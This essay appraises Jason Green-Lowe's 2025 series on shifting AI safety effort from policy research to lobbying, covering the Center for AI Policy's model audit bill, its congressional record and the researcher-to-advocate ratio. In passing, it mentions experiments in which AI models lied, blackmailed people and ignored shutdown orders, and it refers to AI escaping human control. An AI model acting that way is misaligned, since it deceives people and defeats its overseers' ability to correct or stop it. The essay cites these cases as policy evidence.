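# Jason Green-Lowe's case for AI safety advocacy

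## Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy and its lobbying of Congress

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington organization that lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety law from 2023 until its money ran out in mid-2025. In May and June 2025, with CAIP close to shutting down, he published seven posts arguing that people who fear a catastrophe from AI put too much money into policy research and too little into politics. He posted them on LessWrong (as Mass_Driver), a site where AI risk has long been discussed, and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

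After finishing Harvard Law School in 2010, Green-Lowe worked as a litigator at small firms, representing clients with claims over injuries, firings and evictions. He later helped homeless shelters comply with federal rules. Litigation taught him how many loopholes can keep a law from having its intended effect, and the compliance work showed him how much harm red tape does. He says he drafted the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) bill with both lessons in mind. CAIP's launch announcement lists him as legislative director under Thomas Larsen, its first chief executive. He was executive director by April 2024, and for months afterwards he still wrote the legislation and funding applications himself. His current staff profile, MATS's *Jason Green-Lowe*, lists him as senior research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, where he particularly enjoys helping scholars increase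 the impact of their policy research.

AI governance is work on who may build and use which AI systems, how to evaluate them, and what follows when an evaluation raises concerns. It is a separate field from technical research on making the systems safer. Advocacy means trying to persuade officials, directly or through the public, to adopt a particular policy. Green-Lowe also calls it "political advertising". Lobbying is advocacy that asks legislators or their staff to act on specific legislation.

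He planned six posts, but the last topic, how funders choose what to support, took two. The LessWrong collection, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, lists them in this order:

1. *Please Donate to CAIP*: a fundraising appeal and a first-hand account of CAIP's work.
2. *The Need for Political Advertising*: good policy ideas neither spread nor become law on their own.
3. *We're Not Advertising Enough*: the field has about three governance researchers for every advocate, which he thinks is backwards.
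4. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*: the founding research is largely complete, and further delay is dangerous.
5. *Orphaned Policies*: a catalog of ideas that nobody has drafted in usable detail or taken to decision-makers.
6. *Political Funding Expertise*: the major funders mostly employ academic researchers and should hire people who know politics.
7. *Mainstream Grantmaking Expertise*: the same funders judge applications too informally.

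Most of the public detail about CAIP comes from the first post. Green-Lowe wrote it when CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank and could operate for only another month, and he wanted readers to donate. He is arguing for his own organization, but the post is specific enough that outsiders can check parts of it.

### Why Congress

CAIP wanted laws that would significantly change AI developers' incentives and make developers less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models. The dangers Green-Lowe had in mind were bioweapons, intelligence explosions (AI that rapidly speeds up its own improvement) and the gradual loss of human control over important decisions.

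Green-Lowe focuses on Congress because it can overrule companies worth billions and very rarely repeals its own laws, and he finds the alternatives weaker. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, as happened to Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. State laws constrain companies better than promises do, but Congress can override them, and federal politicians can pressure governors. He cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after members of the state's congressional delegation pressed him over it. Voluntary standards fail as soon as one company refuses to join or breaks its word. Green-Lowe says OpenAI broke a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research and paid no financial price for it.

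This argument is stronger on durability than on feasibility. A lasting law is better than a fragile order only if Congress passes it, and by Green-Lowe's own account Congress was passing almost nothing. To show how badly a company could outmatch a state, he also compares the $24 million that Meta spent on lobbying in 2024 with the $20 million budget of the civil division of California's justice department, but the two sums pay for different things. And if lobbying money decides these contests, Congress is vulnerable to it too. Green-Lowe accepted that the wait might be long, and he wanted lawmakers to have a familiar plan ready whenever they felt moved to act, perhaps after a disaster.

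CAIP organized as a 501(c)(4) so that it could lobby Congress freely. Green-Lowe argues that a group that can't tell Congress exactly what it wants will probably not get it. Under US tax law, a 501(c)(4) may also endorse candidates, but its donors generally can't deduct their gifts. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can, but the charity may lobby only to a limited extent. Green-Lowe knew of no other 501(c)(4) that combined a focus on Congress, a public demand for mandatory rules on all American developers, and a grassroots network.

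### The model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP)'s main product was model legislation, a complete draft bill for legislators to adopt or adapt. In its launch announcement, CAIP spoke of building a "stop button for AI," a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor hardware, impose strict liability for extreme harms, and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. CAIP published the first full edition of the bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A second edition in April 2025, which Green-Lowe describes as more friendly to Republicans, relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

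Under the 2025 scheme, the developer of a frontier model must have a private auditor assess its catastrophic risks before release. A small government office, with special powers to recruit technical staff, then judges whether the audit is accurate and complete, and can block deployment if it is not satisfied. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but because no law requires them to, they can limit access to the final model, provide only a preview version, or rush the work. Under the scheme, developers need the evaluator's approval, which gives the evaluator the bargaining power to insist on fuller access and more time.

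The rest of the bill supports this core:

- **Liability.** Model developers, plug-in developers and users who jointly cause a catastrophe would share legal responsibility, so that a large company could not push the blame onto a partner with no money. The federal government could sue over major security risks, and groups of people could sue once they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages.
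- **Hardware.** The largest data centers would have to meet cybersecurity standards and know who their customers are. Wholesalers selling 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter would report it.
- **Emergency powers.** The government could act at once against a system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

Green-Lowe discussed liability at more length in an April 2024 interview on CAIP's podcast, *Jason Green-Lowe on Legal Liability for AI Harms* (2024). He wants liability on top of audits because a government will never know everything a company knows about its own model, and the prospect of damages gives the company a motive to use that private knowledge.

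Green-Lowe says the bill could not guarantee safety or permanently stop anyone from deploying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected it to catch mainly accidental and half-baked releases. He rates the bill higher as a piece of drafting than as a safeguard. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal released a one-page framework in September 2023 but, he says, never published a bill to fill in the details. Mitt Romney and three other senators turned their own framework into a bill in December 2024, but it covered only misuse related to weapons of mass destruction.

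One objection is that audits would let China take the lead in AI. Green-Lowe answers that the bill's security rules would slow the leak of American technology, and that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI pursuing goals of its own, would be a loss for both countries whoever built it. He sees a moderate chance that China will recognize this and hold back, in which case the United States would lose nothing by being cautious. Otherwise, he argues, racing helps only if a reckless developer happens to build an AI that shares its values and China is so close behind that three weeks of extra testing decides the race. He considers that combination very unlikely. Readers who expect AI systems to behave well by default will disagree that the first condition is unlikely, and three weeks is an optimistic estimate for a process in which an office can refuse approval altogether.

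### Activity and influence

By Green-Lowe's count, the Center held 406 congressional meetings and 20 events, made 46 appearances in outside media, and published 14 research papers and 122 blog posts in under two years, with the equivalent of about six full-time staff on average. In December 2023, he and his colleague Jakub Kraus gave an interview to the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy for its episode *The Center for AI Policy talks government regulation*. According to the LessWrong notice for the episode, *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers* (2023), they had met more than 50 staffers by then and were still drafting the bill.

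The total of 406 meetings does not fit easily with Green-Lowe's statement that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. CAIP averaged roughly 50 meetings a quarter over its life, and Congress has 535 members. Either he meant a much smaller group of key offices and committees, or CAIP met with people far more often than average near the end. The second is possible because CAIP did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025.

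Green-Lowe's best evidence that CAIP had influence, beyond holding meetings, is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The kinds of changes he describes are substantial: giving a safety office more power, making safety officials financially independent, and placing new authority with an agency able to use it. But he doesn't name the offices, because doing so would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't compare the drafts before and after. They also can't check his report that legislative directors and committee lawyers routinely came to CAIP for advice.

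Other claims can be checked in public records. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, three sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases, and the House science committee linked to several of its endorsements. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. The Center for AI Policy's page *Jason Green-Lowe* includes regular statements from him through 2024 on Senate and House bills, the presidential debates and SB 1047. CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI company heads in language that Green-Lowe says echoed CAIP's candidate survey. The similarity is weak evidence of CAIP's influence, since anyone asking about the companies' voluntary security commitments would use some of the same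 phrases.

Most of this visible record concerns modest bills, such as funding for voluntary standards or for a public computing bank for academics. Green-Lowe thought that such bills would probably pass without CAIP's help and that other groups were better placed to push them. He reports interest and invitations on mandatory audits, the cause that set CAIP apart, but no sponsor. He does not credit CAIP with any enacted law. The three bills it edited died in the 118th Congress of 2023–24, which he calls historically slow and unproductive. That is a fair excuse for the bills, but CAIP's edits still never took effect. Several offices had invited proposals for the 2026 defense and spending bills, and CAIP submitted fifteen, but it ran out of money before Congress finished either.

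### What the staffers asked

The practical lessons in the first post depend less on how one judges that record. Staffers kept asking whom CAIP represented and what other groups thought of its proposal, because most offices back only bills with a good chance of passing. CAIP therefore needed people whose whole job was to have answers. One organizer recruited volunteers, starting with student AI safety groups, 14 of which came to Capitol Hill in February 2025 to demonstrate AI risks to staffers. Another maintained relations with industry, open-source developers, academics and copyright holders. Green-Lowe writes that CAIP lost credibility when it tried to do without some of these roles.

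Drafting legislation raised the question of which department would run the new office, which a policy paper can leave unanswered. A sound idea can still fail if the law assigns it to an agency that lacks the staff or authority to carry it out.

Staffing was harder than Green-Lowe had expected. The four volunteers who launched CAIP in June 2023 had no political experience. People with a record of caring about AI safety tended to be philosophers and computer scientists, while people who knew Capitol Hill had mostly never thought about it. CAIP hired people from both groups and had them teach each other, but this took time, and the two-year-old organization had little of it.

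They also had to explain more basic things than outsiders might guess. In the third post, Green-Lowe recalls that at least five offices were surprised to learn in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data center is. ControlAI, a group campaigning against superintelligence, later reprinted the passage.

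### Audits or a pause

CAIP's most consequential tactical decision was to ask for audits rather than a ban or pause. Green-Lowe concedes that an enforced global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better. But he reports that proposing one to staffers tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing audits led to respectful interest, invitations to return and meet more senior staff, and requests to edit bills. He also thought the audit bill would help the government prepare for a possible pause. If the government wanted a pause tomorrow, it would not know who owns the advanced chips or which data centers to inspect, and he estimated that this would delay the pause by at least several months. Under the bill, the government would start collecting that information and hiring people to analyze it.

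Green-Lowe does not say how often CAIP tried the stronger request, or with whom, so this is a practitioner's impression. CAIP had told policymakers from the start that extinction risk was its motive, and by his account the request for a pause ended the meetings. Whether lawmakers will listen to talk of extinction is a separate question.

Britain provides good evidence on how lawmakers respond to talk of extinction. ControlAI began systematic briefings there in late 2024. Its campaign statement cites the warning by AI scientists and company heads about "the risk of extinction from AI" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and members of Parliament who saw the statement early on said that nobody would sign it. But García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met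 had signed. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reported that the statement had more than 100 supporters by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings.

Some of her supporters must have come by a route other than the briefings, so those figures do not mean that the briefings had become twice as persuasive. One in three of the first 70 or so is about two dozen people, and even if every one of the next 70 briefings had won a signature, the total would have been under 100. She says that after 40 or 50 signatures, members began introducing colleagues, and constituents' emails made the subject harder to ignore. A campaigner's early refusals may therefore be a weak guide to what the same people will do once others have acted. Green-Lowe got his blank stares at a similarly early stage.

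The British campaign also began by asking for binding rules, a request close to CAIP's. It emphasized the case for prohibiting superintelligence later, as lawmakers got to know the subject, which is the order Green-Lowe recommends. The campaign then went further than he thought possible in Washington. Members of Parliament called for a prohibition in debates in December 2025, and the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the next month. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, adds that eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment for binding powers over catastrophic AI risk, and that the House of Commons had yet to consider it.

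The closest test of Green-Lowe's report is ControlAI's lobbying of Congress. Since mid-2025, when CAIP was closing, ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff while openly asking for a global ban on superintelligence. ControlAI (2026) counted more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March 2026. A group can therefore ask for a ban and still get meetings. But ControlAI has not published how many US offices invited it back, let it edit a bill, or endorsed the ban, so Green-Lowe's claim that asking for audits earns more cooperation per meeting could still be right.

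The mood in Washington has also changed. In 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that any binding requirement on American developers was at the very edge of what Congress would discuss. In April 2026 a House subcommittee roundtable on AI's potential turned to existential worries as members shared their own anxieties, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. That September, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, while Hawley was demanding answers from OpenAI about an attack set off by one of its own tests. Sanders's plan is far from having majority support, but a request with a likely sponsor no longer sounds outlandish to congressional staff.

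Writers who favor frankness also object to softer tactics on principle. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people who hide their real fear behind job losses or data-center water use come across as dishonest, and that the tactic has already backfired. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to CAIP, which stated its fear openly, though it did use panels on AI and music or AI and education to meet staffers who would not otherwise have come. García Martínez also puts honesty first and warns against changing the message to suit the lawmaker's party. Because an advocate who announces that AI could cause extinction has to prove it alone, she starts by handing over the 2023 warning and letting the lawmaker read the list of signatories. She also learned to say early what the lawmaker can do, after one interrupted her to ask. One answer is a draft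 bill, which CAIP had and most groups lacked.

Since June 2025, Green-Lowe has published little that shows whether he has changed his mind about audits, Congress or advocacy. His move to MATS doesn't settle the question, because the series itself calls for making policy research more useful. He does sound more doubtful about how people will respond to job losses. In the first post, he hoped to mobilize teachers, social workers and other professions as AI threatened their livelihoods. By February 2026, his LessWrong profile carried a comment in which he questioned whether the response would be constructive. He wrote that professors, lawyers, accountants and some physicians had lost much of their bargaining power over the previous twenty years, and that policy had hardly changed apart from a brief pushback around the time of Occupy Wall Street.

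## Why policy research needs full-time advocates

CAIP's practice of going from office to office was based on a general view of how ideas become law, which Green-Lowe sets out in his second and third posts. That view led him to conclude that many of the field's researchers should change jobs.

### Knowledge and incentives

Green-Lowe thinks technical safety research lacks knowledge, while governance lacks good incentives. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably do what its makers intend. Once somebody finds an affordable method that works, he expects companies to adopt it without prompting, because engineers and managers want products that follow instructions, inventors want credit, and their competitors want to keep up.

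AI companies have little incentive to adopt good rules on their own, because a company that releases a risky model keeps the profit and prestige while the whole public shares the danger. Green-Lowe argues that everyone involved already understands this, so another paper explaining it won't change the companies' incentives. Someone with power over the companies has to change them, and advocates have to persuade that person to act.

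Green-Lowe is too optimistic about technical ideas. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) cites ratings by SaferAI, which scores how well AI developers manage risk. Anthropic came first with 35%. A company that copied every good practice already in use at any developer would have scored 59%, so the developers are not copying each other's good practices. Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, also complains that more than a year after Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers, a kind of filter against misuse, other labs still had no ready-made version to install.

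Green-Lowe's condition about price covers some of these cases. But a safety measure that costs money and brings in no customers seems to spread about as badly as a policy idea. Companies may adopt such a measure only when a law requires it, which gives advocates more to do.

There are also some gaps in what we know about governance. For example, CAIP's own bill depends on auditors who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and working out how to do that requires research.

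### One hour a year

Green-Lowe argues that policy ideas fail to spread because powerful people stand to lose from them and because almost nobody has time to read them.

The heads of AI companies don't want to share power with officials they neither know nor trust, and they have lobbyists and famous names to help them resist. The chair of the House science committee, whom few voters could name, has little reason to confront the head of Microsoft just because some experts are worried. Green-Lowe overstates the companies' power when he lists Barron's and HarperCollins, which News Corp owns, among the media that Microsoft controls.

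Even well-meaning congressional staff have too little time to consider each policy proposal properly. Green-Lowe imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology and telecoms. If that area contains 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If there are 25 AI proposals, mandatory security audits get one hour a year. Interruptions reduce this to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes of thought, typically by a recent politics graduate who has never tried to code.

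Staffers spend most of their time on what their boss brings them or what is in the news, and none on most proposals, so an average that divides their time evenly is misleading. The lesson still holds, because an advocate's job is to get staffers to look at a proposal they would otherwise ignore. Green-Lowe recommends a two-page handout or, better, a vivid anecdote told in person at an event that a tired staffer would enjoy.

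The example also implies a limit that he doesn't discuss. Staffers have limited time, so past some point extra advocates compete for it with each other as well as with industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people already lobbying on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe sorted the staff of the organizations he knew by job title to see how the field divides its people, using the organizations' public websites and some help from LinkedIn. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff according to what their organization mostly did. He left out government employees, technical researchers, most professors and students, and institutions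 that mainly recruit, raise money or run conferences.

The result for the United States was 202.5 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers, counting two half-time workers as one, and 55.75 FTE advocates. That is about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He also excluded CAIP's ten staff, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and 22 people at Epoch AI, which mostly forecasts AI progress. He left out British institutes because he was counting only the United States, although he thinks much of their work applies there. He names GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center for Long-Term Risk, which together have 64 research posts. Adding each group back to his published totals changes the ratio as follows.

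| Count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With the 64 British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Some researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe allows for this by supposing that all 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. That subtracts the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers and adds the equivalent of ten advocates, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly 3 to 1. At that effectiveness, researchers would have to spend almost half their time on advocacy for the two numbers to be equal.

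Green-Lowe did not publish the list of people and organizations behind these figures. Some of them avoid public association with AI safety, and he feared that a quarrel about privacy would distract from his argument. Readers with a specific objection could email him and ask to see it. Other readers cannot check his classifications, which he calls snap judgments, though he says anyone could rebuild the list in a few hours. His total of 258 FTEs in the United States is at least plausible, since it is below the 500 that McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted at 49 organizations working on AI policy, governance and advocacy.

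### What Q × P leaves open

A lopsided ratio is a mistake only if a different one would work better. The second post offers a rough formula for judging this, in which the value of the movement's governance work is Q × P, the quality of its ideas times the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, even excellent ideas achieve very little.

Both factors count equally in a product, however, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer advocates. A powerful lobby with worthless ideas also achieves nothing, and one with a harmful idea does more harm the more powerful it is.

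A simple illustration, which is not Green-Lowe's, shows what else his argument needs. Let R be the number of researchers and A the number of advocates, with R + A fixed. Suppose quality grows as R^a and power as A^b. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more researchers raises quality by about a%, and 1% more advocates raises power by about b%. The product R^a × A^b is largest when a/R = b/A, so the best ratio R/A is a/b.

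Three researchers per advocate is therefore the right ratio only if research has three times the elasticity of advocacy. If the two elasticities are equal, the field should split evenly, and at the ratio Green-Lowe counted, one more advocate adds about 3.6 times as much value as one more researcher. Moving to an even split would raise the total value by 48% if both elasticities are 1, and by 22% if both are one half.

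Green-Lowe wants more advocates than researchers, so his argument requires advocacy to have a higher elasticity than research. Nobody has measured either elasticity, so he argues from the kind of research the field produces and from how support work functions in other trades.

### Levels removed

The third post sorts governance work by the number of steps between it and a change in AI developers' incentives:

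- **Level 0, government:** passing or enforcing a law that penalizes reckless developers. Judges and regulators work here, and so do insurers where developers need their approval.
- **Level 1, politics:** asking officials for such action, through meetings, lawsuits, campaigns or open letters.
- **Level 2, drafting:** writing the bills, treaties or standards that advocates carry, and supplying them with polls and legal surveys. Green-Lowe would put 10% or 20% of the field here.
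- **Level 3, commentary:** criticizing a proposal, or suggesting one for somebody else to draft.
- **Level 4, theory:** classifying risks, or making predictions tied to no particular policy.

Green-Lowe puts RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at level 4 or beyond. The 73-page paper considers whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, bioweapons or geoengineering, and finds the threat "at least possible" in each case. Most of its recommendations are for further research, and he found nothing in it that an official could act on. If the paper was meant to draw national security experts to the subject, he argues, a paper openly urging them to work on it would do that better.

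Green-Lowe argues that the less directly a job contributes to a goal, the more people it must help to be worthwhile. A full-time surveyor makes sense on a construction crew of 1,000, where every carpenter benefits from a neat grid, but not on a crew of two. If a crew had one carpenter and five surveyors, he would retrain a surveyor as a carpenter even if it took six months, because a second carpenter would add more houses in half a year than a fifth surveyor would in a full year. In a reply to a reader, he applied the same reasoning to research, saying that a first study of neglected diseases could help a million doctors and nurses, while the 200th study of AI risk has about 60 advocates to use it.

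The comparison is persuasive about crowding, but a paper can serve any number of readers, unlike a survey of one building site. That partly helps Green-Lowe, since a few good papers would be enough for many advocates. It also means he has counted too few users, because the 55.75 leaves out committee staff, regulators and foreign governments, who read policy research directly.

Distance on Green-Lowe's scale is also a poor guide to what persuades people. Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment, in which AI models in staged scenarios resorted to acts such as blackmail, would sit at the far end because it proposes no law. Yet Segerie, an advocate, says he uses it in all his presentations to policymakers.

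The value of commentary depends on whether there are live bills to comment on. Green-Lowe doubted in 2025 that anyone should do it full-time, because so few proposals had reached a usable draft. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists seven AI bills or drafts in Congress as of November 2026, some of which would license private evaluators. According to people involved in the drafting, the conditions under discussion included for-profit status and a ban on money from funders tied to AI companies. Such terms could exclude experienced nonprofit evaluators such as METR. Green-Lowe thinks almost any AI governance policy would be much better than none, but a clause like that could leave inspections to weaker inspectors. Preventing this requires people who know enough to notice the clause and advocates who are present during drafting to object to it.

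### Why part-time advocacy falls short

Green-Lowe expects ten researchers who each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy to achieve less than one full-time advocate, even though the total hours are the same. Someone who pitches bills every week can watch officials' faces and drop whatever isn't working. Through regular contact, full-time advocates also build relationships and learn the jargon, manners and dress of Washington. A researcher who flies in twice a year takes whatever meetings are available, while a full-time team can justify paying for an office near the Capitol, the insider news service Politico Pro, and BGov, which lists congressional staff by committee.

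He also thinks research and advocacy suit different people, since the best advocates enjoy meeting strangers and understand them quickly. This is his impression rather than a finding, and it is in tension with his hope of turning many researchers into advocates.

Researchers may overestimate their own influence, too. Recommendations in a paper posted online rarely reach an official, and answering an agency's request for comments guarantees only that some employee will skim the answer. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they spoke to that month and what those officials promised to do differently. If a paper took four weeks, he would have its author spend eight hours trying to get it to a decision-maker.

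Green-Lowe's best evidence that there is too little conversation with policymakers is the ignorance he met in Congress. Some offices knew little about whistleblower law or data centers, and he recalls a House member who, in February 2025, did not know that people cannot simply inspect a large language model to see how it works. Experts had settled these points long before. Segerie similarly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he met at international forums had not yet grasped the basic idea of catastrophic AI risk.

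One meeting seldom fixes this. Segerie cites research on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold long, personal conversations with people on their doorsteps. Ten minutes of it shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The research covered voters rather than legislative staff, who can pass a question to a colleague or ask for a draft. Still, if persuasion takes several visits, someone has to be available to make them.

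Teaching politicians the basics may matter less as AI becomes familiar. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians now have much less use for a neutral expert who explains the technology, because many already hold opinions and some wrongly think they are experts. Advice on AI increasingly resembles ordinary lobbying, which needs allies and political capital. This weakens Green-Lowe's point that informing people brings easy gains, but it strengthens his case for professionals, because an occasional visitor is unlikely to build alliances.

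### Whether to keep a low profile

Some groups that worry about catastrophic AI risk present themselves as mainstream think tanks with broad interests. Green-Lowe believes this fails whether or not politicians are convinced. If they are, the group doesn't stand out among thousands of better-connected policy professionals, and nobody thinks to call it in an AI emergency. If they aren't, they have no reason to trust a group they have caught misrepresenting itself.

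Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing lawmakers, makes a related complaint in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. Alfour says that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, but think tanks worry about respectability as if policymakers had heard the case and rejected it. Segerie admits that he went along with this kind of caution when CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now calls an error. CeSIA declined to sign a joint submission in which around ten civil society groups named no specific AI risk, although most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI.

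There are better reasons for discretion than timidity. Early safety researchers feared that publicity would start a race to build the technology they were warning about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* acknowledges that they had a point, because Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. In the same article, Leicht argues that the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Such a movement could also let extinction risk drop out of a bill that tries to satisfy everyone. Credibility can be lost quickly. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was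 to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies, also in *Transformer*, that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that organized constituencies will decide what the law contains. That is a good argument against staying out of politics, but it doesn't follow that every group should campaign in public. Segerie, despite his regrets, thinks international institutions do limit the access of pure advocacy groups. He would have some organizations work inside those institutions and others outside.

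Green-Lowe's dilemma also leaves out groups that are open about their fears but known mostly for sound advice on other things. Officials may call such a group because it has been useful before. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends a version of this approach, in which advocates propose measures that reduce AI risk and genuinely serve another goal, such as faster vaccine development, and are honest about their motive. Green-Lowe's criticism does apply to groups that hide their motives, which tends to be discovered. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, and the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported this in covering the group's lobbying in Republican states.

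### Staff and money since 2025

Green-Lowe's count describes the spring of 2025 and may be out of date, but nobody appears to have repeated it. Segerie was still quoting the ratio of 3.6 to 1 in mid-2026, when he proposed moving to an even split or perhaps three advocates per researcher.

The largest change is in elections, which the 2025 count barely covered. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 races. One of these groups, the Guardrails Alliance, raised $11.7 million with backing from tech workers. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, found that safety and populist super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, had spent $44.4 million by November 6, against $27.9 million by their pro-industry opponents. Gage counts the Guardrails Alliance as populist, so some of this money came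 from groups whose grievances against the industry go beyond catastrophic risk. Super PACs spend most of their money on advertising to voters. That may make members of Congress more willing to listen, but it doesn't provide advocates to bring them draft bills.

Lobbying has grown more modestly. Legis1 reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI regulation, had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024 when it hired another firm in January 2026. AI lobbying as a whole brought Washington lobbyists almost $130 million in 2025 alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). ControlAI has extended its briefings to Congress, and Encode AI and the Secure AI Project have hired lobbyists in the states.

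Research has grown too. McAleese found that staff in the non-technical field as a whole had grown by about 30% a year. If governance research kept that pace after Green-Lowe's count, the field needed about 17 more full-time advocates within a year to hold the ratio at 3.6. It may well have hired more than that, but spending totals don't show how many people were hired. The new money also hasn't reached every kind of advocate. In late November, Gates wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups remained very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates used to run such a group and was appealing for donations, but was writing weeks after an election in which spending on the AI safety side had exceeded the industry's.

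## Whether to lobby now or wait for more research

Someone could agree that the field needs more advocates but still want to hire them later. Green-Lowe's fourth post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, responds to three reasons for waiting: nobody is sure which policies would help, a premature campaign could do harm, and few people who understand AI risk know how to lobby.

### Uncertainty about which laws would help

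Green-Lowe prefers Congress because it rarely repeals its laws, but that also means its mistakes last. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, saw no consensus even on whether faster AI development was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favored some policies. The technology also keeps changing. In July 2025 Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, ran an essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on why we may not be ready to regulate AI comprehensively. Two months later, his *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* described demands that had already aged badly, including a pause at GPT-4's level of capability and rules triggered when training uses about 10^25 computing operations.

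Green-Lowe replies that this much uncertainty is appropriate only at the very start of a field. Gregor Mendel knew too little to recommend biodiversity laws, but people can now defend wetlands without settling every question in ecology. He thinks AI governance has reached the same stage. Researchers understand why training can give a model goals its makers did not intend, and experiments have caught models lying, blackmailing people and ignoring orders to shut down. At a minimum, he wants developers to be required to consult at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost $1 billion. He says anyone who still objects should name a specific drawback.

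He then answers common objections to regulation. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls developers' threats to move abroad "just theater". He argues that companies other than the giants could afford to comply, since a company with $1 billion for computing can find $1 million for an audit. Some critics who expect big companies to capture the regulator cite the government's closure of cheap Chinatown bus lines in 2012, which a writer at *Reason* blamed on larger rivals, but Green-Lowe notes that federal investigators found seven times the normal rate of fatal accidents on those buses. He also doubts that modest rules would lead to nationalization, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing even the steel mills during the Korean War. CAIP's bill set up an office to revise its thresholds so that they wouldn't go out of date, and he argues that a law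 that prevented a pandemic in 2028 would have been worth passing even if it was obsolete by 2032.

These are good answers to the claim that any regulation will backfire, but they are weaker on the risk that a bill loses its most important part in Congress. Leicht warned in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy* that if alarming test results never affect a release, everyone gets used to ignoring them. An audit law without the power to block a release could have that effect, and a compromise might easily drop that power while keeping the audits.

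Leicht's point that demands become outdated is less of a problem for lobbyists. He says himself that a small expert group can quickly change what it asks for, while a popular movement can't. A lobbyist who has earned a staffer's trust keeps that trust when the policy changes.

### What the trillion-dollar estimate measures

Green-Lowe also offers a rough calculation. He supposes that a law has a 0.1% chance of averting a billion deaths and values each life at a conservative $1 million:

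0.001 × 1,000,000,000 lives × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

Green-Lowe estimates that a strict version of CAIP's policies would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million a year. Over ten years, that is about $11 billion, or roughly 1% of the benefit. The benefit would still exceed the cost even if his inputs were far off. At the value he assigns to a life, a law would justify a year's costs if it cut the chance of such a disaster by about one in a million.

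Green-Lowe is less convincing when he says the cost is under 1% of the industry's 2025 revenue. That implies revenue of more than $100 billion, so "the industry" must include much more than frontier model sales.

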